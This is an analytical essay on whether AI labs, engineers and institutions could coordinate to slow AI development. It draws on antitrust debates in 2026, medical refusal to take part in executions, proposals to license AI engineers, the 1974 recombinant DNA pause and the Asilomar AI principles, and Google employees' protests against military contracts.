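Most of the early proposals in 2026 were about sharing information. In February the FTC and the US Justice Department asked for views on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. In a comment to the agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics cited the argument that fear of antitrust law may discourage labs from testing each other's unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already on the market. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which campaigns for free markets, urged the agencies to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning defined kinds of cooperation that would not expose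 a company to antitrust action.

In July 2026 senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill on how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of advanced models. According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations. Some support for such measures comes from concerns that have little to do with slowing AI development. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for them partly because American labs should work together to stop Chinese labs from copying their models' abilities.

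The argument intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and for permission to coordinate the pace with competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson feared that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies stop competing with each other. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the Trump administration to requests for a broad exemption.

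Within a week of Ferguson's remarks, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). The suit shows that labs may face legal costs merely for discussing a slowdown in public. Its accusation is not evidence of an agreement, and several companies can praise the same idea without agreeing to anything.

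Critics also questioned the companies' motives. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

An exemption could shelter a cartel. Suppose four labs that each release a major model every four months agree to release one a year. Each saves the cost of two releases a year, can keep charging for old models, and loses no customers to a rival's newer one. The agreement may appeal more to investors than to safety researchers. A sincere safety agreement could have the same terms, so to tell the two apart, an outsider would have to look at what the labs did with the extra time and who could end the pause. Even an agreement made sincerely can become one that the labs keep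 because it is profitable.

Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said the 1978 ruling arguably prevents the agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for greater safety. Guidance helps companies predict when federal officials will sue, but it does not stop customers or states from suing.

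An exemption with conditions could deal with part of the cartel problem. Going by the dental board case, the conditions might be that a public official with no stake in the industry reviews each pause and can end it. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capability levels, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Labs can campaign together for such a law, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. Even in the engineers' case, the government accepted that the society could keep trying to influence legislation on bidding.

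## Doctors, executions and the proposal to license AI engineers

American doctors, unlike AI researchers, have a licence that the state can take away and a detailed professional rule about work they should refuse. Since 1980 the American Medical Association (AMA), a membership body, has told doctors not to take part in executions. But states that execute prisoners by lethal injection often want a doctor's help, so the rule has repeatedly brought the profession into conflict with the government.

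### What the AMA forbids

Under the AMA's current rule, *Capital Punishment*, doctors may hold any opinion of the death penalty, but they must not directly cause a prisoner's death, or assist or supervise someone else who does. Prohibited actions include choosing injection sites, preparing the drugs, testing the equipment, monitoring the prisoner's heart, giving technical advice and attending the execution as a doctor. Doctors may still relieve a prisoner's suffering before the execution if the prisoner asks, and may certify a death that somebody else has declared.

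The AMA's list of what counts as participating in an execution is more specific than anything in the computing codes. With a similar list for AI, an engineer could look up whether preparing data for a forbidden model counted as helping to build it. Britain's Supreme Court took a much narrower view of participation than the AMA when it ruled on midwives and abortion.

The AMA has little power to enforce its rule. Alper (2009), in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*, points out that the AMA can at most expel a member, and that only about 20% of American doctors belonged to it. It takes a state medical board to stop a doctor from practising.

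### California, 2006

California planned to execute Michael Morales, a convicted murderer, just after midnight on 21 February 2006. The state used a sedative, then a drug that paralysed the prisoner, then one that stopped the heart. If the sedative failed, the prisoner could be in agony and unable to show it. Morales's lawyers cited state records suggesting that at least six earlier prisoners might have been conscious when they received the later drugs, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*.

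A week before the scheduled execution, a federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, told California it could either use the sedative alone or have a medically qualified person confirm that Morales was unconscious, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman*. Human Rights Watch reported that the state first proposed the prison warden for this job. After Fogel rejected that idea, the state found two anaesthesiologists.

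The two doctors had already agreed to monitor Morales, which the AMA forbids. They withdrew only hours before the execution, after an appeals court's opinion suggested they might have to intervene personally, New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) reported. They called this new role "ethically unacceptable".

Fogel then allowed the state to use the sedative alone if a licensed medical professional injected it inside the execution chamber. The death warrant expired at midnight, and the state gave up two hours before the new starting time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State Halts Execution to Review Procedure*, a prison spokesman said that California could not find anyone willing to give the injection, and that the warden thought it unethical to approach people who might be risking their licences.

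The doctors' refusal stopped the execution because the judge had required someone with a particular skill and the state had less than a day to find a replacement. Robert Lund was in a similarly strong position the night before the Challenger launch. California has not scheduled an execution since, but the doctors were only part of the reason. In December 2006 Fogel ruled that the state's procedure could lead to unconstitutional executions. Years of litigation followed, and in 2019 the governor declared a moratorium.

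The anaesthesiologists were probably less likely to lose their licences than the spokesman suggested. In 1998 a California appeals court had rejected a claim that doctors who took part in executions should lose their licences, because state law provided for their involvement. Doctors had monitored heart rate and breathing at all eleven of the state's previous lethal injections. The two who withdrew seem to have acted mainly on their own view of what a doctor may do.

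### North Carolina's medical board

In North Carolina the threat to doctors' licences was explicit. State law required a doctor to be present at executions, so in January 2007 the North Carolina Medical Board's *Capital Punishment* adopted the AMA's rule only as far as the law allowed. The board promised not to discipline doctors merely for being present, but warned that it might discipline any who did or said something to help with the execution.

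The state's prison department had just promised a federal court that a doctor would monitor prisoners' consciousness. The warden of its execution site asked doctors who worked for the department to take part, but every one he contacted refused, and executions stopped. This is much clearer evidence for the power of a licence than the California case, because the doctors themselves gave the board's threat of discipline as their reason.

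The department sued the board and won. In *North Carolina Dept. of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Bd* (2009), a majority of the Supreme Court of North Carolina reasoned that legislators who required a doctor's presence must have wanted the doctor to use medical skills, not just watch. The majority also reasoned that the board could not punish doctors for doing what the legislature required, because the legislature had created the board. Three dissenting justices thought the legislature had given the board broad power over medical ethics, and that the board had respected the law by allowing doctors to be present.

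The North Carolina General Assembly later barred all state boards from disciplining health professionals who assist at an execution. Its law, *Health care professional assistance* (2013), also declares that lethal injection is not the practice of medicine. In 2015 the state stopped requiring a doctor at executions and allowed nurses, physician's assistants or emergency medical staff to serve instead, according to UNC Media Hub's *HB 307 charts new path in N.C.'s complicated history of criminal justice*. A 2025 law made it possible to use other methods. A death penalty researcher quoted in Elon News Network's *Iryna's Law may spark return of death penalty in NC* (2025) said that a firing squad or electrocution would remove the need for doctors altogether.

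North Carolina has not executed anyone since 18 August 2006, according to NCCADP, a group that campaigns against the death penalty. The medical board's threat was the main obstacle for at most a little over two years of that time. Another court halted executions in January 2007 in a dispute over who had to approve the procedure. After the board lost in May 2009, litigation over a new law on racial bias in death sentences, which The Assembly mentions, helped to keep executions on hold.

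### Doctors who took part

Alper found that, despite medical ethics, doctors took an active part in executions in virtually all states that used lethal injection. In Georgia, for example, a doctor inserted a line into a large vein when nurses could not find a usable one. As of 2009, no US medical board had disciplined a doctor for helping at an execution.

One reason is that only seven states with the death penalty mentioned the AMA's ethical guidelines in their rules for doctors. States also protected the doctors who took part in executions. Illinois barred its medical board from disciplining them after opponents of the death penalty filed a complaint in 1994 over the execution of the serial killer John Wayne Gacy, and other states copied the idea. At least eight declared that lethal injection was not medicine. Many kept the doctors' names secret, so nobody could file a complaint against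 them.

Some of the doctors believed they were following medical ethics. Carlo Musso, who assisted with executions in Georgia, compared a condemned prisoner to a dying patient, saying "his cancer is a court order", and felt obliged not to abandon such people. Others argued that the state would carry out the execution anyway, and that a skilled doctor could at least prevent unnecessary pain. Safety researchers who stay at an AI lab they distrust often reason the same way. This reasoning can lead people to do more than they intended. One doctor agreed only to monitor prisoners' hearts, but was soon inserting intravenous lines and helping whenever something went wrong.

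An execution needs only one or two willing doctors, so a state can usually find them even if most of the profession refuses. Refusal should be more effective at an AI lab, because training a leading model takes many specialists and few people have the skills. But a government that wanted the model badly enough could treat an AI licensing board as North Carolina treated its medical board, by forbidding it to discipline anyone for government work or by declaring that such work does not need a licence.

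### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposed in a 2025 Washington University Law Review article that the United States require engineers who build commercial AI to hold a licence. One of her main examples is the rush to build AI tools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools for tasks such as diagnosis, some within four weeks, and hospitals began using them. A later review of 62 tools found none fit for clinical use, partly because developers had made basic errors in training and testing them.

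Sharma thinks that regulators and courts cannot deal with such failures on their own. Regulators struggle to hire experts and to keep their rules up to date. People who sue often can't prove what went wrong inside a model, and courts may not recognise harms such as a loss of privacy. The individual engineer, by contrast, is there when someone chooses the data or decides that a tool is ready. The proposal has four main parts:

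- **A board.** Congress would create a federal licensing board that included members of the public. It would decide what counts as AI engineering and who is qualified to do it. To keep engineers from using the board against competitors, as North Carolina's dentists did, Sharma suggests giving it as many non-practising engineers as practising ones.
- **Standards.** Engineers would have to follow detailed technical and ethical rules. Sharma's model is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to prepare.
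- **Tribunals.** Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer. Penalties would range from extra training and fines to the loss of the licence.
- **Malpractice liability.** People harmed by an AI product could sue the engineer, even if they had never been the engineer's customers. A court would compare the engineer's work with what competent members of the profession customarily do.

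Sharma also wants one person to be responsible for each product. In 1981, two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer argued that everyone involved in the design was responsible only for their own part, but the American Society of Civil Engineers held that whoever seals a design is responsible for all of it. Similarly, the engineer who approved an AI product would be responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests. That would help with the divided responsibility that Frimpong found at large AI companies. This arrangement would still work if AI systems did most of the engineering, because a licensed person would have to approve the result.

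Critics of licensing say that it often protects people already in an occupation more than the public. Sharma accepts that some American licences are hard to defend. Cosmetologists, for instance, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But critics generally accept licences for work that takes great expertise and that customers can't judge for themselves, and AI engineering fits that description. A personal licence may also be better for competition than a licence for companies or models, because engineers can take it with them when they leave to start a firm.

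### How a licence would help an engineer refuse

Suppose a manager tells an engineer to skip a required safety test to release a product before a rival does. Today the engineer can object, but the manager can give the job to someone else. A licence would change this in several ways.

Skipping the test could end the engineer's career, which is worse than losing one job. A colleague who took over would run the same risk, so the manager would find it harder to replace the engineer. The company might be liable too. Sharma expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a reason not to ask engineers to skip tests. If the company fired the engineer for refusing, courts would probably be more sympathetic than they were to Grace Pierce, because the state would enforce the rule the engineer was following.

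Sharma compares an AI company with licensed engineers to a hospital that wants its doctors to see twice as many patients. The hospital can't insist if the extra work would worsen their care to the point of malpractice, and the company likewise could not insist on a dangerous shortcut. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) calls the licence a "trump card" for engineers, and the later article claims it would embolden them to "pump the brakes on the AI arms race".

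The mechanism solves the developers' part of the social dilemma that Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai describe, and for the companies it works like the penalty in the first small game above. But the hospital's doctors can refuse because their profession broadly agrees on what adequate care is. Whether AI engineers could slow the race depends on which acts their standards would forbid and which developers would have to obey them.

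### Would it slow the race?

Sharma would not require a licence for people who explore the technology in research labs or contribute to open-source projects. Sharma argues that they are not building products for the public, just as doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory are not practising medicine. The exemption is sensible for universities, but at leading AI companies much of the competition happens in research, where staff look for better training methods and test models that customers may not see for months. If engineers needed a licence only to release a product, labs could keep training stronger models as fast as before.

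The board could avoid this by defining AI engineering more broadly. Sharma says the definition must include training models, so it could cover any large training run by a company that sells AI. But the board would need to define "large". Lawmakers have often done this by the amount of computing power used, which Sharma criticises because developers will learn to build equally capable models with less.

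The lack of agreed standards is a harder problem. The law professor Bryan Choi, whose work Sharma discusses, doubts that courts should judge AI engineers as professionals while the field is so new and has so little consensus. In malpractice cases, courts judge professionals by the customs of their own profession. If every leading lab trains models before it knows how to test them for some danger, an engineer who does the same is following custom. The law also protects professionals who act on a minority opinion that responsible experts support, which would help an engineer who thought a training run was safe as much as one who thought it was too dangerous.

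Sharma replies that the lack of standards is a reason to create a profession, because professions produce standards. They can start with crude rules against the worst practices and improve them later. This argument is convincing for hiring and medical tools, since engineers already have methods of testing those for errors and bias. It is less convincing for the most capable models, because researchers disagree about how dangerous the next model will be and which tests would reveal the danger. A board could still require that outsiders test a model before its release, which might slow the race a little. But six years of work on a manual would be far too long, because labs replace their models every few months.

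A federal licence would also not bind engineers abroad. In one of Sharma's examples, Google built facial recognition that could identify strangers, but decided that it was too dangerous to release. Clearview AI, whose founder relied on free code and published research, later sold a similar product. Sharma concludes that the public is "only as safe as the AI ecosystem's weakest link". A federal licence could have restrained Clearview, an American company, but it could not restrain a lab in China, and an American lab might move some of its training to another country. Congress could require a licensed engineer to approve every AI product sold in the United States, wherever its developers worked. That rule would cover foreign companies that want American customers, but probably not a model that anyone can download for free.

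Sharma acknowledges that the process could take years, and adds that the same is true of most regulation. The delay matters more the faster AI develops. The 18 months of greatest danger in Gan's main scenario would probably be over before Congress had passed the law and set up the board. A temporary licence for everyone already working in the field, with a short list of forbidden acts, would be quicker to introduce than a system that starts with degrees and examinations.

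The proposal therefore looks more useful for preventing careless products, like the pandemic tools, than for slowing the leading labs. To do both, it would have to cover research, and other countries would have to cooperate.

### The failed licence for software engineers

In 1998 Texas became the first US state to license software engineers, whose work is similar to that of AI engineers. The ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society were then working together to define what a software engineer should know, but they disagreed about licensing. In 1999 the ACM's Council declared its opposition because it considered licences premature and did not believe that they would make software more reliable. Opponents also worried that a licence would give the public false confidence, since nobody knew how to guarantee that a licensed engineer's software was safe. Candidates also had to pass a general engineering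 examination, which covered subjects such as thermodynamics that few programmers had studied.

The ACM withdrew from the joint work in 2000. The IEEE and the NSPE went on to support the specialist examination, which NCEES later dropped for lack of candidates.

Sharma's licence would be compulsory, so low demand would not be a problem. The ACM's objection is more relevant to AI, because it is similarly unclear whether anyone knows enough to certify that a person can build the most advanced models safely. The episode also suggests that AI researchers' associations might oppose a licence, and Congress would then have to create the profession without much help from the researchers.

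### An oath for AI researchers

Sharma wants licensed engineers to promise, like doctors, to do no harm. Others have suggested an oath without licensing. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, called for a voluntary oath for scientists when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In 2018 the Microsoft executives Brad Smith and Harry Shum raised the idea of an oath for people who work on AI. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, responded by adapting a modern version of the Hippocratic oath.

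An oath has some advantages over a licence. It needs no legislation, and researchers in any country can take it, including those Sharma's licence would exempt. If most of a lab's staff took one publicly, each would have more reason to expect support from the others, and in a Stag Hunt that expectation can be enough to change behaviour. The case of the California anaesthesiologists also suggests that professional ethics can lead people to refuse even when they have little to fear from a licensing board.

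A general promise to do no harm, however, leaves people free to disagree about what harm is. Musso thought his duty to patients required him to help at executions. The Supreme Court of North Carolina found that a doctor who watched for signs of pain, so that the warden could stop the execution, was acting consistently with the promise. An AI researcher could take the same oath and conclude that the best way to prevent harm was to build a dangerous model before someone less careful did. The AMA's list of forbidden acts leaves much less room for such arguments. Vagueness also weakens an oath in court, as Pierce found when she relied on hers.

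An oath can be enforced without a full licensing system. Since 2015, Dutch law has required bank employees to take an oath to put customers' interests first and to weigh the interests of society. They don't need a professional licence to start work, but a disciplinary body can fine those who break the associated rules of conduct or ban them from working in banking for up to three years. A similar scheme for AI labs would still need a law and a clear list of forbidden acts, but it could begin before anyone agreed on what an AI engineer should study.

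## The 1974 pause in genetic engineering and the 2017 Asilomar AI principles

In 1974 a group of American biologists, worried about recombinant DNA, asked colleagues around the world to pause a promising line of research on it. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. No licence, oath or law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In 2017 AI researchers and executives met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the biologists had settled the matter, and drew up principles that included one against racing.

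### From one refusal to a shared one

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals. In 1971 his student Janet Mertz told a summer course that she planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer gene, so he called Berg to object. Berg was annoyed and skeptical, but after consulting colleagues he put the experiment on hold (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*).

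Berg's restraint did not delay the field for long. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, put frog DNA into *E. coli* and showed that the bacteria copied it. Morrow thought a frog gene much less likely to raise safety concerns than a tumour virus. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg heard about the work only after they had finished and was upset that his group had lost its claim to be first in gene cloning. Other scientists were asking for plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry new genes into bacteria. Some wanted them for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY* that he was "really shocked."

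Berg chaired a committee that the National Academy of Sciences had set up after scientists at a 1973 conference voted to ask for one. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in the journal Science. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

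- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or in other viruses.

Work like Morrow's could continue, although Berg and his colleagues urged caution. The pause would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The group also called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen.

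### How the pause ended

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre on 24 February 1975, seven months after the letter. Most were scientists, but companies and government agencies sent representatives and 16 journalists attended, according to Cobb (2025) in *Money and murder*. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained that scientists and their institutions might be liable if the research hurt anyone. Grace found that this talk frightened many participants and made them more willing to accept limits. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly backed the organisers' recommendations. Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter, voted against them.

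The conference participants agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of physical protection, from lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory up to airlocks and compulsory showers. For riskier experiments, scientists would also use bacteria and plasmids that could barely multiply outside a laboratory, and they promised to share these freely. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The pause ended because the participants thought they could contain the danger, though nobody had yet shown that the permitted experiments were safe.

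The conference had no power to impose its recommendations, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned them into detailed guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, so it could punish breaches by withholding money, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The guidelines still do not have the force of regulation, but an institution that takes any federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, including privately funded projects, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*.

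Members of Congress proposed laws on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s but passed none. The guidelines soon became looser. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that the December 1978 version suggested moving the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

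So the biologists never had to decide whether to give up the research permanently. Grace is unsure they would have given it up over a moderate but unproven danger, because many wanted to continue their experiments and some thought nobody should ever restrict science.

### Why the pause held

NIH funding explains why scientists obeyed the guidelines, but the pause came earlier and nobody enforced it. Berg wrote that it was "universally observed", and Grace relies on that account. Since nobody was checking, a discreet breach could have gone unrecorded. But a biologist had little to gain from a secret experiment, because credit came from publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach to the whole field.

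The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the small size of that field made a voluntary agreement easier, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make one harder today. The signatories were among the most prominent molecular biologists, and they were giving up experiments that they or their colleagues might have done first. They kept the list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it. They also proposed a meeting within months, so scientists who complied could expect a decision fairly soon.

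Self-interest also helped sustain the pause, since laboratory workers would probably have been the first to be infected by anything dangerous. Many scientists also expected the government to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. Because the leading laboratories had publicly committed to waiting, the others lost little by waiting too, and the situation was probably closer to a Stag Hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma. A single case cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, or whether the pause would have lasted three years instead of seven months.

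### Who was left out

Berg's organising committee considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss both eugenics and who should control the direction of research, but did not invite him. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique.

The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, calls the conference "an inherently political event". In her view it served to support an earlier decision to have NIH develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to keep the most fundamental questions about future uses off the agenda. Berg answered this kind of criticism by saying that those uses were still far off and that the urgent question was whether experiments people were already planning could make anyone ill.

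Berg's narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days, but it also left the judgment of risk to people whose careers depended on the research. Several scientists noticed that their colleagues tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, told Grace that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had affected his own work. AI researchers writing a code for themselves would probably have the same bias.

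Excluding the public may also have caused problems later. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), J. Benjamin Hurlbut argues that self-regulation of this kind can protect scientists' freedom in the short run but has ended in "reactive distrust".

### What changed when companies entered

Commercial interests were already present during the pause. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Some Stanford biochemists worried about how it would look for the university to seek a patent while its scientists were telling others to go slow. Berg feared that publicity about the application would derail the discussion of safety. Yi found that few people in the field knew about the application before or during the Asilomar meeting. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, three months before NIH issued its guidelines.

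Several groups then raced to clone the gene for insulin, which could provide a large new source of the drug for people with diabetes. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. His laboratory learned of the mistake in February and continued to work with the results for a time before destroying them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory at the same university wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

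The guidelines were strictest for natural DNA from animals and viruses, because it might contain unknown and dangerous fragments. Boyer didn't want to work in a maximum-containment laboratory, so Genentech avoided these restrictions by paying chemists to build an artificial insulin gene. It then produced human insulin before its competitors did.

Yi sees little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology. Grace is more positive, reporting that companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the known breach happened in a university laboratory under competitive pressure, and Genentech's detour avoided much of the danger that the rules were meant to prevent, and competitors are more likely to follow a rule if they can still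 win by a safer route.

Berg doubted that the approach would work again. In 2004 he wrote that newer disputes in biology often involved economic self-interest and deep moral disagreement, so a similar conference would end in acrimony. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) quotes a stronger warning from 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late".

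### The Asilomar AI principles

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, held its own Asilomar conference in January 2017. The conference produced the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that people could then sign online. It has 5,720 signatures. The signatories include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI.

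The fifth principle, on avoiding a race, reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

The race clause lacks the specifics of Berg's letter, which listed the experiments biologists should stop and what had to happen before they resumed. AI developers had no common safety standards in 2017, so it was unclear which shortcuts they were promising to avoid, and nobody was responsible for checking. A company's chief executive could therefore sign without changing any of the company's plans.

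Some of the difficulty was obvious at the time. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Susan Craw said the clause would be hard to police and would depend on people accepting it. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought AI researchers would first have to develop a shared culture, which they lacked because they came from so many fields. The article also quotes Musk as saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. He was describing a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which signing the principles makes little difference.

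The signatories' companies have since cooperated in some ways. In 2023, Google and OpenAI joined Microsoft and Anthropic to found the Frontier Model Forum, which shares safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic later tested each other's released models.

AI labs have also kept racing. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. No leading lab agreed. Musk signed the letter and launched a competing lab, xAI, the same year. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to check that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The change makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on how careless its rivals are, which the race clause was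 supposed to prevent. By 2026 employees of AI companies were signing a new letter about the pace of development.

Blue and Hogan criticise both Asilomar meetings for letting experts set the terms on which the public would discuss a technology. They consider the second worse because wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI coordinated it, whereas publicly funded scientists led the first. The point about financial interest applies better to the companies than to the many academics who signed the principles. But those academics could not stop a training run at OpenAI or Google, while the signatories of Berg's letter could stop their own experiments.

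### The conditions AI labs lack in 2026

| Condition | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Leading AI labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Few, and in close contact | Few, but commercial rivals in competing countries |
| Main source of money | One public funder | Investors and customers who want better models |
| Reward for breaking a pause | A paper that would reveal the breach | A stronger model, whose training can stay secret |
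| Length of the stop | Seven months | No agreed end |
| Way to resume safely | Weakened bacteria and sealed rooms | No agreed equivalent |
| Legal risk of an agreement | Slight | A possible antitrust suit |

Only the first condition still holds, and only in part. The cost of computing power keeps the number of leading labs low, so a pause would need few participants. But the labs do not share a funder who could make restraint a requirement for support, as NIH did. Their chip and data-centre suppliers could do something similar by refusing to serve a lab that broke an agreement, but they earn more when the labs train larger models. Governments could order the suppliers to refuse, though a government that regards AI as a contest with another country may not want to.

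An AI pause might also have to be much longer than the biologists' seven months. In Gan's model, a common limit on research added more than four years to the most dangerous stage of development. A company that waited four years while a rival kept going could lose most of its customers, a much larger loss than the few papers the biologists gave up.

Containment may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Using weakened bacteria burdened biologists very little, since they could still do the experiments they cared about, and the Asilomar participants expected the bacteria to improve laboratory methods as well as safety. An AI lab can keep a model on computers with no outside connection, but the model then loses most of its value because customers can't use it and it can't work on their systems. A lab that contained its best model for long would lose the market to its rivals.

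## Google's staff and military work, 2018 to 2026

For eight years, some Google employees have pressed the company to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance, a narrower aim than a pause on research. They won a written promise in 2018, but Google withdrew it in 2025 and gave the Pentagon broad rights to use its models in 2026. By late 2026, staff at DeepMind, the company's AI lab, were trying to use a union to win the right to refuse such work.

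### Project Maven and the promises of 2018

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to recognise objects in drone footage. The next month 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it, as Belfield (2020) recounts in *Activism by the AI Community*, and several people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. In October it also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion.

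Belfield attributes the success of such protests to a shared culture among AI researchers and to their bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can harm the other if they disagree. AI specialists were scarce, and even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares. The paper opens by quoting DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who said the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet".

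Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, took over Google's work on Project Maven. The protest therefore changed what Google did without depriving the Pentagon of the technology. It also gave Google a reputation as a supplier that might back out, which still worried some officials in 2026.

Google published its AI Principles in the same month that it gave up Maven. Its list of "Applications we will not pursue" included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind already had a stricter promise. Hassabis has said that when Google bought the lab in 2014, the agreement barred any military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind, its co-founders and the senior Google engineer Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which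 select and kill targets without human control.

The disputes continued despite the principles. In August 2018 staff found out about Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. Two employees who organised against it wrote that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies under a $1.2 billion deal called Project Nimbus. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract prevents the companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular parts of the Israeli government. So even if Google's managers had later agreed with the protesters, they could not have let the contract lapse, as they had with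 Maven.

Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Critics point to training materials leaked in 2022, which showed that Israel's Ministry of Defense could use Google's face detection and object tracking tools. Google fired more than 50 people in 2024 after employees held sit-ins at its offices, according to AI Directory, which cites The Verge. The comparison with 2018 is not exact, because a company can punish a sit-in more easily than a petition. But after the firings, anyone thinking of protesting had to take the risk of dismissal seriously.

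On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI Principles that dropped the earlier bans on weapons and surveillance. According to the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), his reason was that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. This extends to countries the argument that a careful lab should build powerful AI before a careless one does. It can justify dropping almost any restriction that a rival country's companies do not share.

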